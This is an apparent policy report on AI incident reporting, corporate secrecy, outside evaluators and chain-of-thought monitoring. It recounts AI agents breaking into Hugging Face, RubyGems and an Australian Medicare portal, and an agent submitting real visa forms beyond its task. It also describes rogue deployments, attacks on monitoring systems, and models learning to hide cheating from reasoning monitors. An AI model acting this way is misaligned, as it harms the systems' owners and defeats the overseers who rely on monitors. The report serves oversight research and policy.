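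Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages to examine, so their evidence is circumstantial, though fairly strong. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, points out that many packages had "oai" in their names or author details. He is more impressed that the agents fetched similar files and used similar tricks to the agents that had attacked some disused wikis. OpenAI had already admitted that the agents in the wiki attacks were its own. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that the company was looking into the claim.

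In the Australian case, OpenAI accepts that its agent was responsible. On 18 June the agent got into government systems, including a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

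Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email to the government agency concerned. OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, so roughly 58 days passed before it noticed and 26 afterwards. A deadline that starts on discovery could have shortened only those 26 days. OpenAI says it waited to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency was also slow, taking 11 days after it read the email on 11 September to ask OpenAI for details.

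SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of either attack, even if OpenAI had noticed both immediately. There were no known injuries, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and nobody has shown that the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's silence about RubyGems doesn't prove that it was hiding anything. Willison thinks OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its records after the Hugging Face incident, or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems. The Australian case suggests that OpenAI might also have known and been waiting to finish an investigation. The public can't tell which explanation is right, but a definition that made such attacks reportable would at least have forced OpenAI to say.

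Companies do sometimes disclose incidents that SB 53 would hardly have required them to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The government processed none of them. Anthropic told the government about the incident and published an account in October.

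### Thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. These thresholds create the incentive in the first row of the table, because the developer pays for the safeguards only after finding the ability. The developer also chooses the threshold and the test, and judges whether the result counts. SB 53 legally requires large developers to keep their promises, which makes the promises more credible but also raises the cost of crossing a threshold. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small next to the $20 million safeguards in the example, so it may do little to encourage thorough testing.

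There is no public evidence that a developer tested weakly because crossing a threshold would have been expensive. The Financial Times did report in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, but the newspaper's sources blamed competition with other companies.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune reported that the company had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. Nobody has shown that OpenAI put off developing a better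 test to avoid the safeguards. But without one, OpenAI used its own judgement to decide whether its framework required them.

Some developers have done the opposite. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed its stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out that need. OpenAI did much the same two months later for the biological risks of ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted as though the third row of the table applied, where uncertainty leads to safeguards. However, they adopted this approach voluntarily and could abandon it if it became too expensive.

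The absence of a documented case is only weakly reassuring, because a developer that tests half-heartedly has no reason to write down why. Better evidence would be internal messages that link the amount of testing to a threshold, or a series of models that score just below a threshold.

### What happened in other industries

Volkswagen sold cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and change how the engine ran. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software.

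The false assurance harmed infants and children. Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, compared parts of the United States that received more and fewer of the cheating cars. They estimate that a 10% increase in car exhaust caused by the cheating raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8%. The emissions rules still don't count as a reversal, because the relevant comparison is with having no rules for any car. But the case shows how far a company may go to pass a test. Volkswagen had to commit fraud because the regulator had specified the test, whereas an AI developer that designs its own test can get a reassuring result legally.

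Experiments on conflicts of interest are better evidence that disclosure itself can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from students who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this conflict, and about $24 if they did.

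Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more, but not enough. They earned less than guessers who didn't know about it, and their advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the expected discount and feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

Later results are mixed:

- The same team reported a similar effect with estimates of house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).
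- Ismayilov and Potters, in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), found no effect in either direction.
- Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser.
- Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

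So disclosure can make advice worse, but it doesn't do so reliably, and it seems to work better when the audience can act on it. The last result is encouraging because it suggests that a duty to report dangers could lead developers to remove them. But Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew whether they had a conflict, while a developer can also have nothing to declare because it never looked for dangers. None of these experiments gave advisers that option.

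### Making thorough testing worthwhile

The simplest reform is to define incidents by facts that are easy to establish. If a model's unauthorised access to someone else's computers were enough to require a report, the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian government would have qualified, and so would the one on RubyGems if the investigators are right about who was responsible. Arnold and Llerena suggest somewhat looser triggers, including events that are unexpected or that reveal a security failure. They would keep the initial report short so that a wide definition doesn't create a heavy burden.

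A wider definition on its own could make the incentive worse, because only developers that look would have more findings that count against them. It therefore needs to come with a duty to look. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. An inspector can check whether a developer keeps and reviews its logs without knowing what is in them, so the state could penalise a failure to look even when nobody yet knows what the developer missed. Legislators could also start the reporting period when a competent monitor would have noticed the incident. In Australia, that rule might have covered much of the 58 days.

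GovAI also wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are far more common than disasters, as aviation authorities have found, so a large developer that reports none for a year would look suspicious. But if every failed attempt to leave a sandbox counts, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the serious ones, so near-miss reports probably need to be brief and grouped.

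Outside testing addresses the incentive more directly, because the tester doesn't pay for the safeguards. But the result depends on who pays the tester. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants stayed under the existing rules, hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

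The trial combined several changes, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also much easier to measure than what a model could do with skilled help. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that outside testers may provide little protection when the developer selects and pays them.

Rewards for reporting can help too. Since the 1970s, US law has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to cap fines for companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000 documents. Some were probably marginal studies that companies sent to be safe, but the duty alone had apparently left a great deal unreported. GovAI proposes trying out a safe harbour, a promise of lenient treatment for AI developers that report early and candidly.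 This would reward developers for disclosing what they know, but do less for those that have avoided finding out.

For capability thresholds, requiring safeguards by default is more promising, because the developer then needs a good test to avoid them. This would delay some harmless models, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a test was good enough.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

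California hasn't yet amended SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked in August for a stronger version. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), in which he asked state officials for advice by 16 November. He told them to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those developers had recently reported. He also asked about placing independent verification organisations inside the developers' laboratories.

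Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they call for wider incident reporting, standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout training, development and use. The state-set standards and independent testing could fix the weakness in the internal-use summaries if they include a minimum standard for assessments. All of this needs legislation. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information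 about serious incidents.

According to Hoefer, a White House task force says developers must disclose incidents immediately and is designing a process for doing so. Federal agencies have also published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary.

Congress has passed none of the three major AI proposals described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it caused harm. But that version said little about what a report must contain and gave officials no power to demand documents, and the revised version still sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced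 model. Of the three, it comes closest to making thorough testing in a developer's interest, provided that the regulator can recognise and reject weak tests. It would do less about models that a developer never plans to release.

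## Company secrecy and outside oversight

A regulator can reject a weak safety test only if it can see how the developer ran it, and developers keep most of that information to themselves. They have good reasons for some of this secrecy, but rules that protect the information from theft can also keep it from outsiders who would have noticed a mistake.

### What companies keep secret, and from whom

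Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because a developer can't get a stolen copy back or stop the thief from removing its safeguards. Companies also hold other dangerous information, such as a model's best answers in a test on designing viruses and details of unpatched software flaws.

Companies keep other secrets mainly for commercial reasons. A company that has spent heavily on a training method doesn't want competitors to copy it, and it doesn't want customers or courts to learn about its failures. Keeping a powerful method secret can also serve safety, because a competitor who copies it may use it less carefully. A company can therefore sincerely describe a commercial secret as a safety measure, and outsiders struggle to tell when that description is merely self-serving.

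| What the company keeps secret | What an outsider could do with it | What overseers need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without safeguards | To run the model on the company's computers |
| Dangerous knowledge | Carry out an attack | A few specialists who can check it |
| Unrepaired flaws | Break in before the repair | Full details for whoever can repair them |
| Training methods | Build a competing model | Enough to judge why a model misbehaves |
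| Incident records | Sue or embarrass the company | Most of the record |

Secrecy works as intended when it keeps out attackers and, for commercial secrets, competitors. It causes problems when the same rule keeps out regulators, outside evaluators or the company's own staff. As the table suggests, overseers need to run a model but hardly ever need a copy of it, which is what an attacker most wants.

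Secrecy towards staff can be the most dangerous kind. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed serious weaknesses in its design. The Soviet authorities kept it quiet, and operators of similar reactors, who most needed the warning, learned little from it. In 1986 one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl during a test run by operators who didn't understand how unstable it could become. Secrecy was only one cause, along with the bad design and the operators' rule-breaking.

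A simple model shows why the best number of people to let in is usually small but not zero. Suppose n reviewers see a secret, each has a chance l of leaking it, and each has a chance k of spotting a dangerous flaw. Then

expected harm = H × [1 − (1 − l)ⁿ] + F × (1 − k)ⁿ

where H is the harm from a leak and F the expected harm from the flaw if nobody reviews it. The figures below are invented, with H = 100, F = 10, l = 0.5% and k = 20%.

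| Reviewers | Expected harm from leaks | Expected harm from the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 11.8 |

By the formula, five reviewers remove two thirds of the harm from the flaw, while 25 cause more harm through leaks than they prevent. But the formula assumes reviewers notice problems independently. Colleagues who trained together and report to the same manager probably miss the same problems, so a few outsiders may help more than many additional insiders.

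Whether the top row is a reversal depends on what the secrecy was for. If a company shuts out testers who would have found a security hole, and a thief then uses that hole to take the weights, secrecy has increased the harm it was meant to prevent. If secrecy prevents theft but hides a model's tendency to attack other companies, the attacks are a side effect. If the company defends its secrecy as protecting the public from its models in general, both theft and attacks count as harms the secrecy was meant to prevent.

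### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

OpenAI initially said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly denied that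 the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak tried to follow the rules on dealing with METR as they then stood. The investigation had no precedent, they write, and OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time".
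- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He coordinated this with board members and senior executives, told his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

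They also deny giving The Information the material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They have heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this reason. Even if it is correct, that description could cover anything from passing on trade secrets to speaking more frankly than a manager liked.

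The public doesn't know which rule each researcher allegedly broke, what information went to whom, whether this harmed anyone, or what the written policies said at the time. The wording of the policies matters most, because OpenAI calls them clear and Korbak and colleagues describe them as unfinished. Dated copies of the policies and the messages to METR would probably settle much of the argument, and an independent reviewer could read these documents without publishing them.

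Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a sensible rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. OpenAI also has to be able to dismiss people who are careless with secrets if it is to protect its model weights. The claim that enforcing an information rule removed people who were helping outside oversight remains unproven, though it has some circumstantial support.

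### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

Korbak and colleagues warn that the dismissals are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Wang puts it more strongly, writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". A chilling effect is plausible, because employees who can't tell what OpenAI allows will be cautious and drop some conversations that it would have allowed.

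Nobody seems to have measured this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. So OpenAI's work with METR did not visibly end with the dismissals, although the testing may have taken place before them.

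In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic talked to Axios about the dangers of unreleased models, so fear had evidently not silenced everyone. But they spoke anonymously, whereas 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition in the summer asking for help to slow AI development. People may have become more afraid, or they may have been discussing more confidential matters.

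Anonymous briefings point to a risk that the dismissals will expose more of OpenAI's secrets, if strict enforcement pushes worried staff from approved channels to the press. METR had agreed to let OpenAI remove confidential details from its report, but journalists make no such promise. Such a shift is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it has happened.

An older case would fit the same pattern if the employee's account is accurate. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI fired him in 2024. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning over the memo, and that OpenAI later told him it was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. The memo was about preventing theft, so punishing him for it would have discouraged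 employees from raising concerns that help protect the company's secrets.

OpenAI could easily collect better evidence by comparing the number of internal safety reports, and of staff contacts with outside evaluators, before and after October. An outside body could also run an anonymous survey at several companies, which would help separate the effect of the dismissals from a general rise in anxiety about AI.

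### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A more drastic form of secrecy is to stop releasing the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies were debating this in November because many no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful models safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Others suggested keeping the models internal and offering products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

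Keeping a model internal removes some dangers. The public can't trick it into helping with an attack, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. Fewer people have access, so unusual behaviour should be easier to notice.

Secrecy doesn't remove the danger that the model itself will do something harmful. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents couldn't yet make these deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months. A model could also still be stolen, and the theft would be a worse surprise if nobody outside the company had studied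 what the model could do.

A company that withheld a model would also lose most of its outside critics. Customers report strange behaviour, academics publish experiments, and testing companies compare models on the same questions. Companies also usually publish safety results and invite evaluators in when they release a model. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long argued that releasing AI to the public helps to find its flaws early. If companies withheld only their strongest models, outsiders would be studying weaker ones and guessing about the ones that matter most.

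Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic has a financial interest in saying so, because it earns money by releasing models, but the Hugging Face attack supports the claim. Anthropic also said that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

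Outsiders can examine a model even if the company doesn't release it. For its risk report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies also disclosed how they used the models internally. With that kind of access, keeping a model internal could well be safer than releasing it publicly. Without it, the policy could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because companies would give their most dangerous models to their own researchers, on their own networks, with fewer people in a position to object.

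### What evaluators give up for access

METR could do that work because four companies let it. No law obliged them to, and they can stop.

The terms of outside reviews vary. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without guardrails. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms.

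Some of those removals had a commercial purpose. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. Keeping this material from competitors also limits what regulators and other researchers can check. METR was able to state at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, which is a useful protection.

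METR takes no payment for this work, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI in the investigation. Concern about future access is probably the stronger influence, since an evaluator knows while writing that it may not be let in again if it embarrasses the company. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

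Even evaluators who don't care about money or prestige face pressure to soften their findings. If METR believes that losing access would leave nobody outside watching, it has a public-spirited reason to do so. Companies that expect embarrassing findings can also decline to take part, so the published evaluations may make the industry look better than it is.

However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, and it didn't redact the transcripts it gave them. METR still contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive, and its October tests exposed faults in OpenAI's monitoring. METR also reports that the four companies gave it more editorial independence for the risk report than evaluators had previously received. Its dependence on the companies has clearly not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings, though outsiders cannot know how many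 it has toned down.

Public officials got much less information than the nonprofit, even though the nonprofit has no legal authority. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked OpenAI in August for logs of the incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them and had pointed to a conference presentation. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in September when the company had told its own Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and why it had not disclosed other incidents. California, which has the power to demand documents, says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information.

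OpenAI had a reason to prefer METR, since a politician might publish logs containing attack techniques. Secrets can also leak from any evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify secure arrangements with officials, but not letting the company choose its own examiner.

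### The cryptographic flaws of December 2026

The strongest recent case for secrecy came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

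The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a quick software update can't fix them. Organisations have to replace the affected cryptography with newer standards that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over this and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Anyone who had the method before then could use it against systems that hadn't switched.

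Secrecy does relatively little harm here because defenders can protect themselves by moving to the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, other developers could guard against a repeat only if they knew how the agents had got out and what they were trying to achieve. It is therefore useful to ask of any secret whether the people at risk could defend themselves without knowing it.

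The arrangement also kept overseers informed. The government knew about the problem before the public did, and the public learned that it existed and what to do about it. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

Secrecy made the announcement hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points to two US government notices from 2 December. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, separately warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The notices may be compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. But a hospital deciding how much to spend on switching encryption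 this year can't check the evidence for itself.

The secret may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. In their statement, the companies acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored in the hope of decrypting them later.

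Telling a government first is also risky, because governments attack other people's systems too. The NSA knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying without telling Microsoft. It warned the company in early 2017, apparently after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft issued a repair in March, a group published the attack code in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used that code to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Earlier disclosure would have given users years to install the repair. In the 2026 case, by contrast, the US government urged everyone to switch, so the public has at least had a warning.

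Both companies are strengthening their safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers gain confidence in a system by trying to break it, and the safeguards may also block some of them, much as commercial guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July.

### Keeping oversight while limiting publicity

Other fields have found ways to tell the people who need to know without telling everyone:

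| Arrangement | Who learns the secret | When the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Whoever can repair the flaw | After the repair, or at a deadline | Somebody has to be able to repair it |
| Cleared inspectors | Officials or accredited auditors | Usually conclusions only | They can grow too close to the company |
| Whistleblower protection | Regulators or senior managers | If they act on the report | It covers only certain people and recipients |
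| Legal protection for researchers | Researchers, from what they can reach | When they publish | It gives no access to internal models |

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details once the flaw is repaired or a fixed period has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days. By mid-2019, makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws it reported. The deadline matters because it stops the maker from delaying forever. The cryptography announcement has no public deadline. Ninety days is far too short to replace cryptography everywhere, but the companies could commit to publishing their methods once certain critical systems had switched. For incidents like the Hugging Face attack, a similar rule could require a developer to tell victims immediately and regulators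 within days, and publish a full account some months later.

Inspectors with security clearance are a good option when information should stay secret for longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, with access to the site and its records, and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. On-site inspectors don't always catch problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, although inspectors had been on site throughout. The commission had also let the owner delay shutting down the plant for the relevant checks, partly to save the owner money.

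AI has nothing equivalent yet. In July, Reuters (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill from six members of the House of Representatives that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Developers would have less control over their auditors because the government would decide who was qualified. But a security audit may not cover why a model misbehaves. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep this promise, and they fear the company will use their dismissal as a reason not to.

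Whistleblower protection lets employees report problems that inspectors miss. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks without retaliation. In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so they may not protect an employee who reports a dangerous but legal decision about AI.

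California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report activities by the developer that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act, not to outside evaluators such as METR. So the law might not help Korbak even if his account of his dismissal is entirely accurate.

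Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients. This would protect a conversation with an evaluator such as METR but not a leak to a competitor. US trade secret law already makes a similar distinction. Since 2016, it has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

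Researchers outside the companies need a different kind of protection, because testing a system without permission can break computer-misuse laws or the company's terms of use. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, so researchers would also need the developer to promise not to. Even with that promise, they have nothing to test when a model and its mistakes stay inside the company. Outsiders linked OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack only because the agents had left traces in public.

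## Grading a model's written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought usually reveals more about why it acted than the public traces of its activity that outsiders can study. METR could work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to get from Hugging Face largely because it could read their reasoning. During training and use, another model, called a monitor, usually reads this reasoning and flags signs of cheating or deception.

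OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. The monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting. This makes sense, because an agent that edits a test file might be repairing it or cheating, and the edit alone may not show which. A model also often needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so training for correct answers favours reasoning that helps produce them.

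*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how each training decision could affect it.

### Why developers avoid grading it

Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have found that penalising plans to cheat in a model's written reasoning can remove those plans from the text while the model continues to cheat. In this kind of training, a monitor checks the reasoning for such plans, and the grader subtracts points when it finds one. The penalty is meant to reduce cheating by making the plans rarer.

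This can leave a developer worse off even if the model cheats less. Suppose the developer stops all the cheating its monitor detects, so that only undetected cheating does harm:

undetected cheating = attempts to cheat × (1 − detection rate)

With invented figures for 1,000 tasks:

| | Attempts to cheat | Detection rate | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning not graded | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
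| Reasoning graded, monitor still works | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| Reasoning graded, monitor mostly fails | 60 | 20% | 12 | 48 |

In the last row, the model cheats 40% less, but the amount of undetected cheating rises almost fivefold. Because detected cases fall from 90 to 12, the developer may wrongly think it has nearly solved the problem. If grading cuts attempts to 60, the detection rate must stay above 83% for undetected cheating to fall.

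### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

To know which row it is in, a developer needs a way to measure how informative the reasoning is. OpenAI's 2025 study introduced 13 evaluations for this, of three kinds:

- Some change the task and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. For example, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the reasoning reveals that the model used it.
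- Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and check whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- The rest use behaviour that researchers can establish independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and check whether a monitor can predict it from the reasoning.

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it flags by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

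OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning helped. A small model that reasons at length can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Models did much worse on a test of whether their reasoning reveals that they are telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI later released much of the test material so that other developers could report comparable scores.

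### Anthropic's accidental grading

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward calculation, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had failed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task), the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The error was confined to office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's description of the error does not explain how staff discovered it.

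Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier episodes. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples to grading, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process once it noticed that error.

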